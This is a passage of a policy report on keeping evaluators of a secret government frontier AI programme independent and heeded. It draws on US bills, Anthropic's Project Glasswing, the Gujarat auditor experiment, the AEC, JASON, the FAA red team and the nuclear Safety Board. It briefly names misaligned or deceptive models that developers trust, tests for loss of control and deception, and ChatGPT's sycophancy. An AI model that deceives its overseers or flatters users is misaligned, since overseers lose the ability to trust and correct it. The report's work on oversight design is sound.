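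Keeping the newest model off the list would protect more secrets, but it would also defeat much of the facility's purpose. Kokotajlo's main worry is a misaligned system that its developers trust while they are still using it in secret. Researchers who got the model only after its successor had replaced it might explain what went wrong, but too late to prevent it.

### Bills that would put testing at the Energy Department

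In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would give the Energy Department a much larger part in AI testing. The energy secretary would have 90 days to set up a programme for testing any AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

Developers would have to take part and hand over anything the secretary needed for the tests, possibly including the model's code, weights and training data. They could not release a model without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The department would run classified tests for problems such as loss of control, deception and use by a foreign adversary. Its red teams would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers. "To the extent feasible", it would also arrange classified assessments by independent third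 parties and blind evaluations of models.

The secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The programme would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill would give evaluators a legal right to evidence that CAISI can get only with a developer's consent. But it would not create a user facility. It contains no open call through which an academic who suspected a fault could apply for time on the model. The developer would get a formal report and Congress would get the yearly plan, but the department would not have to publish the results.

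It is also doubtful whether the bill would cover a secret government programme. It applies to people who build or substantially modify AI systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". A company that built a model solely for the government, under a classified contract, could argue that its model was not built for such use. Congress would need to name such contractors in the bill if it wanted the tests to apply to them.

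The bill has not made visible progress. In mid-2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed the bill's latest action as referral to the Senate commerce committee on the day it was introduced. An earlier proposal, the Department of Energy AI Act of 2024, would have combined AI risk evaluation with a wider research programme costing $2.4 billion a year. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* lists that proposal as defunct.

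For now, the department's laboratories test AI for weapons risks through the TRAINS Taskforce and in partnerships with companies. NERSC's AI call is open to people who have never used the centre, but it is for teams that want to do science with AI. The department therefore has most of what a testing facility needs, including secure buildings, supercomputers and a well-established way of choosing among proposals, but nobody has yet put them together for this purpose.

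### The fifty organisations with Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview under a scheme called Project Glasswing. This was a large experiment in restricted access, though it was not designed to scrutinise the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners: the large technology companies Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other recipients built or maintained critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

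These organisations got access because they had important software to protect, and their task was to find its weaknesses before attackers with similar models could. Within weeks they had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on the first results. So a few dozen organisations can accomplish a lot with a restricted model, but the flaws they found were in their own code, not in Mythos.

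Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical and confirmed 1,587. Anthropic had by then reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. It expected many more fixes, but some maintainers had asked it to slow down. A testing facility for a secret model could likewise find faults faster than the programme's engineers could deal with them.

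Some outsiders did test Mythos Preview itself, but the results Anthropic cites, from Britain's AISI, the security company XBOW and others, all concern the model's skill at finding or exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced about 150 more participants in June, named safety testers only as a priority for later. The new participants instead filled gaps in industries such as power, water and healthcare. There was no open call through which alignment researchers could apply to study the model.

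Most European governments also had to wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* cites Politico's interviews with officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, and it had not been able to test the model. AISI had tested it, probably because it already had the technical staff and a working relationship with the company. An open call would at least let a less well-connected body make its case to reviewers.

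The US government also influenced who got access. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the administration opposed an expansion to 120 companies. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the administration's concerns included security and whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and other users. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quoted a company spokesperson's reply that "compute is not a constraint". The June expansion followed several weeks of work with the government and others, and reached organisations in more than 15 countries.

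Foreign users can lose access quickly. Ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using it and the related Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company could comply only by switching off both models for every customer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented.

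Some Glasswing members, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept access to the earlier Preview. But the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which had been about to join, learned that it would no longer get access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

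An interruption of just under three weeks would take up almost half of a six-week visit to a testing facility. A facility that admits foreign researchers should therefore agree with the government beforehand on who may suspend them and for what reasons. It should also promise to save their work and, if the government lets them back in, to extend their visit by the time they lost.

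## Keeping evaluators independent of the programme they examine

A government that can suspend visiting researchers because they are foreign can also suspend a tester whose findings it dislikes. It is hard to predict whether officials would do this, but an organiser can check an evaluator's independence by using contracts, budgets and staff rules to identify each power officials have over it.

| Power | Where to look | What could go wrong if the programme holds it |
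|---|---|---|
| Choosing the evaluators | Appointment rules | Managers pick people they expect to be agreeable |
| Paying them | Budget | Managers cut the team's money after a bad report |
| Granting access | Access agreement | Managers withhold the records that would explain a fault |
| Renewing the contract | Contract terms | Evaluators soften their reports as the renewal date approaches |
| Dismissing them | Employment and clearance rules | Managers remove a critic, and the others notice |

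It is harder to check whether evaluators share the programme's goal. Someone who believes the country must build AGI before China does may excuse a fault without any pressure from a manager. Warning signs are that the evaluators' employer plans to use the finished model and that many of its staff used to work on the model.

Brundage and colleagues propose requiring private auditors of AI companies to disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose a cooling-off period for people who move between a company and an auditor.

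A secret programme could adopt all of this, but cooling-off periods would shrink an already small pool of evaluators. If 30 people left the programme each year, a two-year wait would keep 60 people out of evaluation at any time. The middle estimate of available evaluators is about 480. It might be better to let former staff advise the evaluators on how the model works, but not let them judge anything they helped to build.

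Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the project have one internal team manage the risks and another estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. This would stop people from grading their own work, but both teams would still depend on the same leaders for their jobs.

### The hold that a clearance gives

A cleared evaluator who upsets the people running a secret programme could lose access to every classified model, and with it most of her career, whereas a private auditor who upsets a client loses only that client.

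The programme could end an evaluator's access without accusing her of anything, through steps that would look like routine administration. A manager could decide that her task no longer required access to a compartment. Her sponsor could let her contract end, which would also end her reason for holding a clearance.

An agency can also suspend or revoke the clearance itself. The person can usually appeal within the government, but outside review is limited. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance.

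Officials have used this power against prominent critics. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of Los Alamos, who had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission cited his character and associations. In 2022 the energy secretary annulled the decision, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

A dispute with one person can also affect colleagues. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. He also ordered them to suspend the clearances of staff at Krebs's employer, the security company SentinelOne. Krebs resigned from the company a week later. An evaluation company that depended on classified work might therefore discourage employees from voicing criticism before any official had complained.

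A secret programme needs some way to exclude spies. It could keep the power to suspend an evaluator for a few days in an emergency, while an agency with no part in the programme decided whether to make the suspension permanent. That agency would also sponsor the evaluators' clearances. A manager who wanted to narrow an evaluator's access would have to give the agency a written reason, and the agency could check whether the request came soon after one of the evaluator's reports. Waiting for the agency would carry some security risk, but managers could no longer remove a critic quietly.

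### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Good experimental evidence shows that people report differently when the organisation they examine no longer has power over them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment conducted with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator.

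The system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories still chose and paid their auditors. The average fee that factories reported was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

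The two-year experiment covered 473 factories. About half kept the old system, and the researchers changed four things for the rest:

1. They assigned an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
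4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the invented figures were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention. The new system lowered the rate of false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

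The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, or roughly a fifth of the usual spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the greatest risk from honest reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the factories that could not choose or pay them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

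Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue the changes support one another. A higher fee without repeat measurements, for example, could just give the auditor more money for the same false report.

### What carries over to state employees

Government evaluators of a secret model would already have a salary that did not depend on pleasing a private client. They would have no reason to cut corners, as the Gujarati auditors did, to undercut a rival's price. But their salary would come from the government that wanted to use the model, and they could still worry about promotion or losing access to the next version.

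Making evaluators public employees is not enough by itself. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because the state's own inspections seemed to have failed. The experiment on those audits did not test whether the state's inspectors would have done better under different rules.

Random assignment could work well for government evaluators. If three cleared organisations could test a model for hacking skills, an office outside the programme could draw lots to decide which one tests each new version. Programme managers could then neither reward a lenient evaluator with the next job nor avoid a strict one. Random assignment would be harder for tests of nuclear weapons risks, because only a few laboratories have the knowledge to run them.

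Repeat measurements would also work here, at least for results that someone can reproduce. Suppose an evaluation team reports 50 test results, of which five are false, and another team repeats ten chosen at random. The second team has about a 69% chance of repeating at least one false result. An evaluator who expected such a check would have a strong reason to report honestly.

But repeating tests does not reveal which tests the first team avoided. Auditors in Gujarat had to measure a fixed list of pollutants, while an evaluator looking for unknown faults has to decide what to test. A team that wanted to please its managers could report every result accurately but skip the tests most likely to embarrass them. The second team should therefore spend some of its time on tests of its own.

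Bonuses for accuracy would be riskier. They worked in Gujarat because a second measurement gave a reasonable estimate of the truth. If a secret programme paid evaluators for agreeing with one another, it would discourage them from reporting something the others had missed.

The regulator in Gujarat could fine or close factories it did not own. In a secret programme, the same government might own, examine and use the model. More honest reports would then have less effect, unless the officials receiving them had a reason to act on them other than the programme's success.

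### The Atomic Energy Commission and its critics

Under a 1954 law, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote commercial nuclear power and regulate its safety. It also built nuclear weapons. Walker (1992) notes in *Containing the Atom* that weapons and promotion took up most of the agency's attention and resources. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency in Congress, had great influence over it and largely shared its enthusiasm for nuclear power.

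John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin researched the effects of radiation while working at Livermore, a laboratory that the University of California ran for the Atomic Energy Commission. In autumn 1969 they told a conference of engineers that federal limits on radiation were too loose. They calculated that if everyone in the country received the permitted average dose of 0.17 rads a year for life, there would be 17,000 more cases of cancer annually. They acknowledged that actual doses from the nuclear industry were far lower, but wanted the limit cut to a tenth of its level or less.

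The AEC's commissioners decided not to restrict what the two men said, and to let other scientists criticise them instead. But Roger Batzel, an associate director at Livermore, pressed Tamplin to change his next paper, which discussed reactor safety and called for a halt to building new plants. Walker calls this censorship indefensible, but says the paper Tamplin eventually delivered was still forceful.

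Gofman later described a much more threatening atmosphere. In an interview for the Department of Energy's *Oral Histories*, he recalled that the Joint Committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, said of earlier critics, "We got them, and we'll get you." Gofman also said that two colleagues privately agreed with his calculations but were afraid to help, and told him he was safe because he had a university professorship. These are one participant's memories, recorded about 25 years later. Walker cites a witness who confirmed that Holifield gave Gofman a hard time but did not confirm the threat.

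By July 1970, Tamplin had lost 11 of his 12 staff. Gofman had lost two of 12, which he considered no worse than the cuts elsewhere. The laboratory blamed its budget and said that seven of Tamplin's staff had moved by mutual agreement. Walker accepts that budgets were falling across the AEC's laboratories, but concludes from the size of Tamplin's loss that it was "retaliatory in intent and effect". Walker wrote the book for the agency that took over the AEC's regulatory work. The agency gave him full access to the documents and control over his conclusions.

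The AEC investigated the charge itself. Two of its officials visited Livermore and found no evidence of reprisal, according to the September 1970 minutes of its Advisory Committee for Biology and Medicine. Senator Edmund Muskie, who had held hearings on the issue, rejected their report as biased and asked a scientific association to investigate instead.

Many radiation experts, however, thought Gofman and Tamplin had exaggerated the danger by assuming that small doses over a long period did as much harm as one large dose. An AEC commissioner estimated that the plants then operating, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra case of cancer or leukaemia a year. Gofman and Tamplin also accused their opponents of lying and incompetence. Walker thinks they alarmed the public needlessly.

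The AEC's own regulatory staff had been arguing for tighter limits before the dispute began. In early 1970, the Joint Committee blocked their proposal to set lower numerical targets. In June 1971, after more than a year of public controversy, the commissioners proposed design targets for new plants that would cut the public's exposure to about a hundredth of the existing limit, even though the Joint Committee objected again.

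So the AEC's regulators saw a need for change even though they shared its mission, but that arrangement left them answering to people who could overrule them to protect the industry. Public attention helped to change that. According to Calabrese's *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*, Gofman's testimony to the Senate also led to a new scientific committee on the risks of radiation.

Unlike Gofman and Tamplin, cleared evaluators of a secret model could not speak at a conference or appear on television. If a manager took away 11 of an evaluator's 12 staff, newspapers would probably not find out. Protection also has to cover evaluators who turn out to be partly wrong, because nobody can identify them at the start of a dispute.

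Congress divided the AEC with a law in October 1974, and the two new agencies opened in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). One took over research and development. The other was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which describes its founding as a response to widespread criticism of the AEC's conflict of interest. Even though the dispute was public, the split did not come until five years after Gofman and Tamplin's conference paper.

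### Cleared scientists who contradicted officials

Other cleared experts have been able to disagree with the agency they advised. JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists, many with clearances, who study technical problems for the US government. In 2006 it reviewed how long plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, would last before ageing made the weapons unreliable.

The answer mattered because the NNSA wanted a new factory to replace old pits. In its plans, the agency had put the minimum age for replacement at 45 to 60 years, extrapolating from pits that were 42 years old, according to Arms Control Wonk (2006), a nuclear policy blog. If that was right, the country would soon need to make many new pits.

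JASON found that most types of pit would last at least 100 years, and that the government was already carrying out or planning remedies for the rest. The NNSA itself announced the result in November 2006.

The weapons laboratories had also contradicted the earlier estimate. Their own recently finished studies found that most pits would last at least 85 years, as Arms Control Wonk reported that month. Those studies had already undermined much of the case for urgency, and JASON took their conclusion further. Still, a group of cleared outsiders had examined classified evidence and reached a conclusion that was inconvenient for the agency's plans.

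Several features of the arrangement probably helped. Congress had ordered the review, so the NNSA could not simply cancel it. Many of the scientists had permanent university jobs and could afford to lose the work, a security that Gofman's colleagues envied. The question was also narrow enough to settle with measurements, whereas people can argue for much longer about whether an AI model is trustworthy.

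JASON still depends on the NNSA to release its findings. Congress again required JASON's latest study of plutonium pits. The study's summary, *Plutonium Aging Executive Summary* (2026), bears a notice restricting it to the agency and its contractors, though the NNSA has since published it. Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* suggests the conclusions may weaken the agency's case for prioritising large-scale production. But according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study*, the study also recommends building some pit production capacity in case problems appear later, so both sides can cite it.

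The NNSA has also let readers see a disagreement. When it passed on a letter about pit ageing from JASON (2019), it attached the laboratories' responses and said that those responses did not necessarily reflect its own views. A secret programme could do the same with an evaluator's report, so that readers saw the criticism and the reply together.

### Red teams from rival laboratories

The United States no longer tests its nuclear weapons by exploding them, so it relies on a yearly assessment of whether they still work. The directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia each prepare a report, as does the military commander responsible for the weapons. The energy and defence secretaries send the reports to the president by 1 March, and the president must forward them to Congress by 15 March, according to GAO.

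Each laboratory must also submit its assessment to a red team. The U.S. Code's *Title 10, Armed Forces* requires the team to include experts from both other laboratories, challenge the assessment, and give its findings and recommendations to the director of the laboratory under review. A Livermore physicist reviewing the Los Alamos assessment knows enough to find a weak argument, has the right clearance, and returns afterward to a job that the Los Alamos director does not control.

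However, the director of the examined laboratory receives the team's report and also sets up the team, which gives the director some power over who asks the questions. The three laboratories also share a customer, the NNSA, and an interest in convincing Congress that the country needs their skills. They could all be slow to notice a problem that made their usual methods look unreliable.

The law shows that the government can require cleared experts to challenge one another every year. The public cannot tell how often those challenges have changed a director's mind, because the details of the assessments are classified. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) found that even these three laboratories all drew most of their reviewers from their own staff.

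A secret AI programme could use the same idea if it had two development teams, each with members who regularly examined the other's models. A rival team would enjoy finding faults and would understand the technology well. But the teams would probably have learned the same methods and share blind spots, so this could be only part of the scrutiny. A programme with a single team would have to borrow examiners from private AI companies, which might want to learn its secrets.

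### Budgets and contracts that officials can cut

JASON has twice nearly lost its role as a government adviser. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, dropped the group after it refused to admit members the agency had proposed. Another Pentagon office took over the funding later that year. In 2019 the Pentagon decided not to renew the contract through which JASON did most of its work, saying this made economic sense. The NNSA then gave the group a temporary contract.

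JASON kept control of its membership in 2002, but only because it was willing to lose its main sponsor and later found another. In 2019 it was rescued by the agency whose estimate of pit lifetimes it had contradicted. Both episodes suggest that an evaluator is safer with several customers. An evaluator in a compartmented programme might have only one, because other agencies would not know the work existed.

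A permanent office established by law can also be vulnerable. Congress created the Pentagon's office of operational test and evaluation in 1983 to assess independently whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. The president appoints its director with the Senate's consent, and the director reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. The office's formal protections are much stronger than JASON's.

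In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. The remaining staff would be 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Hegseth said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The law protected the director's post and the duty to report, but not the staff needed to do the testing.

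Cutting the office may have been a genuine attempt to save money, and some of its work may have been redundant, but outsiders could not easily tell whether either was true. Livermore gave a similar explanation for taking away Tamplin's staff, as did the Pentagon for dropping JASON. A manager who wanted to weaken an evaluator would also find a budget cut easier to defend than a dismissal.

Congress could protect the evaluators of a secret model by fixing their minimum number and budget for several years, in a classified part of the law if necessary. It could also require 60 days' notice of any cut. These rules would make the evaluation office harder to reform if it became slow or complacent. That would waste some money, but having no testers would be worse, because officials would have to rely on the programme's own account of its model.

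### The NSA as both standard-setter and judge

The testing scheme under Executive Order 14409 raises similar problems. In the Federation of American Scientists' October proposal, Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides whether a model meets it. Nobody outside has both the expertise and the access to catch mistakes. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* also criticises combining a classified benchmark with a final decision by the director.

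The Treasury and CISA help to build the benchmark, and the director has to consult several officials, so the NSA does not have complete control, though none of those officials can veto the decision. The existing scheme looks more independent than a similar one would be inside a secret programme.

| What to check | NSA tests a company's model | NSA tests a secret government model |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | The president, by executive order | The president or the defence secretary |
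| Who pays | The government, not the company | The government, which also pays for the model |
| Who grants access before release | The company, voluntarily | The programme's managers |
| Who can dismiss the evaluator's head | The president | The president, who could also dismiss the programme's head |
| Does the evaluator want the model to succeed? | Partly, because it uses such models | More strongly, if it helped to pay for the model or plan its use |

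President Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh as the NSA's director in April 2025. Nothing suggests that the dismissal was related to AI testing, but a successor would know that they could be dismissed too.

Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks, the threshold is 60, and a new model completes 58. If the NSA can adjust the threshold after seeing that score, it can base its decision about whether the model is covered on something other than the score. It might want the model covered because the developer may then give the government up to 30 days of early access to a powerful hacking tool. Or it might want to leave the model out to avoid a quarrel with a company whose help it needs.

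Outsiders could not detect either kind of adjustment, because the threshold is classified. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that even the developer may not learn how its model did. A developer that did learn of a mistake could not rely on the order to challenge it in court, because under a standard clause the order creates no enforceable rights.

For now, the double role does limited damage. A company can release a covered model without permission, and once the model is public, other people can test how well it hacks. They would probably find out if the NSA had badly underestimated it. They could not correct the agency this way if the model stayed secret.

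One inexpensive remedy would be to record the threshold with another agency before testing begins, so that the NSA could not change it unnoticed. CAISI could then repeat a random fifth of the tests, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has less reason than the NSA to want a new hacking tool.

Liu wants federally funded research centres to check the evaluations. But the four proposed centres already work with the agencies running the scheme, so they would have a reason not to embarrass the NSA. An office outside the Defense Department should therefore choose the centre, pay it and decide whether to renew its contract.

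A secret programme would need more thorough separation. CAISI could set the standards, a centre chosen by lot could do the testing, and a third body could repeat a sample of the tests. None of them should report to the official responsible for delivering the model. If the NSA were going to use the model, it could advise on how attackers work but should not have the final say on whether the model passed.

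All of these bodies would still belong to the executive branch, and a president determined to use the model could replace the people in charge of them. Congress could guard against this by giving GAO, its own audit office, the right to observe the tests and repeat any of them. The head of GAO serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early. GAO would have to hire or borrow specialists who could test a frontier model, and the programme would have to admit them to its compartments. GAO could still only report what it found, unless Congress also gave someone the legal power to stop the programme.

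## Getting findings acted on when they cannot be published

Officials can ignore even an evaluator who has excellent access and complete independence. When a serious fault in a commercial model becomes public, customers and critics press the developer to respond, as they did over ChatGPT's sycophancy. A classified report might reach only the official who would have to delay the model to deal with the problem, and that official could accept the findings and still let the model go ahead.

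A secret programme could use rules to create some of the pressure that publication creates. The rules could require leaders to answer each finding by a deadline and let evaluators appeal to Congress if the answer was poor. They could also allow an inspector general to investigate, protect the jobs of staff who object, and give someone the power to stop training. Similar rules have a mixed record elsewhere in government, and much depends on what happens when officials don't reply.

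### The airport red team

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a red team in 1990, after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. Its four to eight agents travelled to major airports in the United States and abroad and tried to get past security. Ordinary FAA inspectors put a fake bomb in an uncluttered bag, where an X-ray operator could easily see it, because the FAA wanted its tests to be fair to the airlines. The red team hid the device among other objects, as a terrorist might.

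The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles federal whistleblowers' disclosures, described the results in a letter to the president. The team planned 60 tests of the X-ray screening of checked luggage in Frankfurt in 1996. Screeners missed the device in all the first 13. The FAA paused the tests so that the American airlines could improve, resumed them a few months later, and ended the project after another 18 misses. If the screeners had been catching even 10% of the devices, the chance of 31 misses in a row would have been only about 4%.

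The team's reports went to the FAA's security headquarters, which sent letters of correction to airlines and imposed some fines. But headquarters did not routinely show those letters to the red team, or to the field offices that were supposed to make sure the airlines improved, and it did not track whether anyone had fixed the problems. After Frankfurt, a regional manager trained screeners with X-ray images of the bags they had missed, and Germany agreed to add further layers of security, but nobody told the red team about either step.

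Bogdan Dzakovic, who had joined the team in 1995, alleged that managers had deliberately suppressed its findings to protect the airlines. In February 2002 the special counsel referred the allegations to the transport secretary, and the department's inspector general investigated them.

| What Dzakovic alleged | What the inspector general found |
|---|---|
| Managers deliberately suppressed bad results | No deliberate suppression, but serious mismanagement and a failure to use the results |
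| Managers told agents not to return to airports that had done badly | Not substantiated; follow-up testing was not part of the team's role |
| A manager ordered the team to give airports' FAA staff advance notice, to protect the airlines | He did order it for tests of one type of scanner, but said it was to avoid wasted trips; failures rose slightly afterwards |
| An official had data left out of a study to flatter some screening software | Not substantiated, because witnesses disagreed; the study had other irregularities |

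Dzakovic called the investigation of these incidents superficial. In *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic* (2003), he told the commission on the 11 September attacks that the team had breached security "up to 90% of the time" and that managers had sometimes ordered it not to write up its findings. The inspector general did not confirm those orders but confirmed that the team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence.

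James Loy, who headed the agency that took over airport security, wrote that the old system had sent reports to headquarters "that were never acted upon". The letters, fines and training in Frankfurt show that he overstated this. Acting on the reports would not necessarily have prevented the attacks of 11 September either, since the hijackers carried knives and much of the team's work concerned explosives.

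The special counsel concluded that aviation security suffered equally whether officials had suppressed the findings or neglected them. A secret AI programme could therefore fail because officials neglected its findings, even if no one hid them. Loy's agency responded by setting up a system to track recommendations and follow up on late replies. An AI programme could track faults in a similar way, name a person responsible for each one, and have the evaluators who found it test the fix.

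### A board that officials must answer

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to advise the energy secretary on safety at the sites that make and maintain nuclear weapons. Sosson (2026), in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, quotes the law's description of the secretary as both "operator and regulator" of these facilities, so the Board's advice goes to the person who runs what it examines. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), it has about 110 staff and oversees roughly 100 facilities. It cannot close a facility or impose a fine, but the energy secretary has to answer its recommendations. The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) gives the procedure:

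1. The Board sends the secretary a draft and allows 30 days for comments.
2. It publishes the final recommendation. The secretary then has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part, and the Board can allow up to 45 more.
3. If the secretary rejects any of it, the Board repeats or revises its recommendation. The secretary has 30 days to make a final decision and must send the reasons to six congressional committees.
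4. If the secretary accepts, a plan is due within 90 days. The department has another year to carry it out, and must explain any further delay to the committees.
5. If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat to the public, it also sends its recommendation to the president, who makes the decision.

Classified information is exempt from publication, but the deadlines and the reports to Congress still apply. A secret AI programme could use almost the same procedure, and members of Congress would learn of a refusal even if the public did not.

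But the programme would need much shorter deadlines. The energy secretary could accept a recommendation, meet every deadline and still take about 530 days to finish the work (30 + 45 + 90 + 365). Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 within half a year.

The duty to answer can keep a disagreement open after an agency rejects a recommendation. When the Energy Department rejected a 2019 recommendation about its tritium facilities in South Carolina, the Board asked for a yearly report on safety improvements there, but the report due in April 2026 did not arrive.

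### The Safety Board loses its quorum

The Board should have five members and needs three for a quorum. It fell to two in January 2025, when its chair retired, and the acting chair's term ended that October, according to the DNFSB Office of Inspector General (2025). GAO explains that after a year without a quorum, the Board can give only non-binding advice. Its engineers can keep working, but the Board cannot issue the formal recommendations that the secretary must answer.

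In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* criticized the White House for still not having nominated enough Board members. The Board also lacked a quorum from October 2023 to July 2024, under the previous administration, and has not had all five members since 2017.

The Board is also losing access. In a July letter to Congress, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) listed eight requests that the Energy Department had explicitly refused in the first half of the year, and called its access problems "the most significant in its history". For example, the department would not provide the schedule of subcritical experiments, which test nuclear materials without a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Board also could not finish a safety review of electrical testers used on nuclear explosives at the Pantex Plant in Texas.

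The department and the Board disagree about who decides what the Board may see. In a March 2026 memorandum, the department asserted that the secretary can refuse access to anything outside the Board's jurisdiction. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) replied in an April letter to the secretary that the law requires access to whatever "the Board considers necessary". The Board reads the law as letting the secretary refuse only individuals who lack a clearance or do not need the access for their duties.

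The department reasonably points out that some of the meetings it closed were mostly about buildings the Board does not oversee. But if the department alone decides what is relevant, it can keep a fault from the Board by treating it as outside the Board's oversight. A secret AI programme could likewise keep faults from evaluators by interpreting need-to-know narrowly.

Some career officials also told the Board that they had not answered certain requests because it lacked a quorum. The Board says the duty to cooperate applies even without a quorum. The year before, department officials had told GAO that the Board's status did not affect their day-to-day dealings with it.

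After a similar dispute in 2018, Congress changed the law to require "prompt and unfettered" access instead of "ready access", and told the two agencies to agree on how to work together. This time the response has been slow. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reported on 23 November that the Board still lacked full access to the nuclear site in Nevada, more than four months after its letter to Congress.

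The public now sees less as well. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026) reports that the Board suspended publication of many of its routine safety reports in July. But outsiders can still follow the dispute because the Board's letters are public. In a secret programme, the people responsible for a similar loss of access might be the only ones who know about it.

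### A board that could say no

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a centralised AI project have a board of technical experts, appointed much as the Safety Board is but with binding authority from Congress. The project's engineers would have to present a safety case before and after the main training run, before anyone used the model internally, and before the model received new permissions. They could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed. As far as possible, the board would judge only technical safety. A geopolitics division and the wider policy establishment would make strategic decisions, such as whether to negotiate with rivals after a pause.

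| | Advice only | Safety Board | Hastings-Woodhouse's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | FAA red team | Nuclear weapons sites | A proposed AI project |
| Must leaders reply? | No | Yes, usually within 45 days | Yes, because they need its approval |
| Can leaders overrule it? | Yes | Yes, but they must explain why to Congress | No |
| What happens if leaders ignore it? | Work continues | Work continues | Work stops at the next checkpoint |
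| What happens if its seats are empty? | Nobody gives advice | It cannot issue formal recommendations | Work stops, if the law counts votes against all the seats |

The most important difference could be the effect of empty seats. A president can weaken the Safety Board by nominating nobody, but would have to fill the binding board to keep the AI project going.

The voting rule would need careful wording. If approval required four votes on a five-seat board, the project could not pass a checkpoint while two seats were empty. But if the law required four-fifths of the members in office, a single remaining member could approve everything.

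The president could also fill the board with supporters. No party may hold more than five seats on the Postal Service's board, but Heckman and Wagner (2026), in *USPS nominations test the future of bipartisan boards*, reported that the administration had so far nominated only Republicans to it. By law, no more than three of the Safety Board's five members may come from one party. If the AI board had the same limit and needed four votes, at least one member from outside the president's party would have to agree.

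Binding authority would also help the AI board get information. The Safety Board can only complain when it does not receive a document, while the AI board could refuse to approve a model until its members had seen the training records. Hastings-Woodhouse wants board members to have the same access as on-site contractors. That access might be very limited in a compartmented programme, so the board should be able to name the records it needs.

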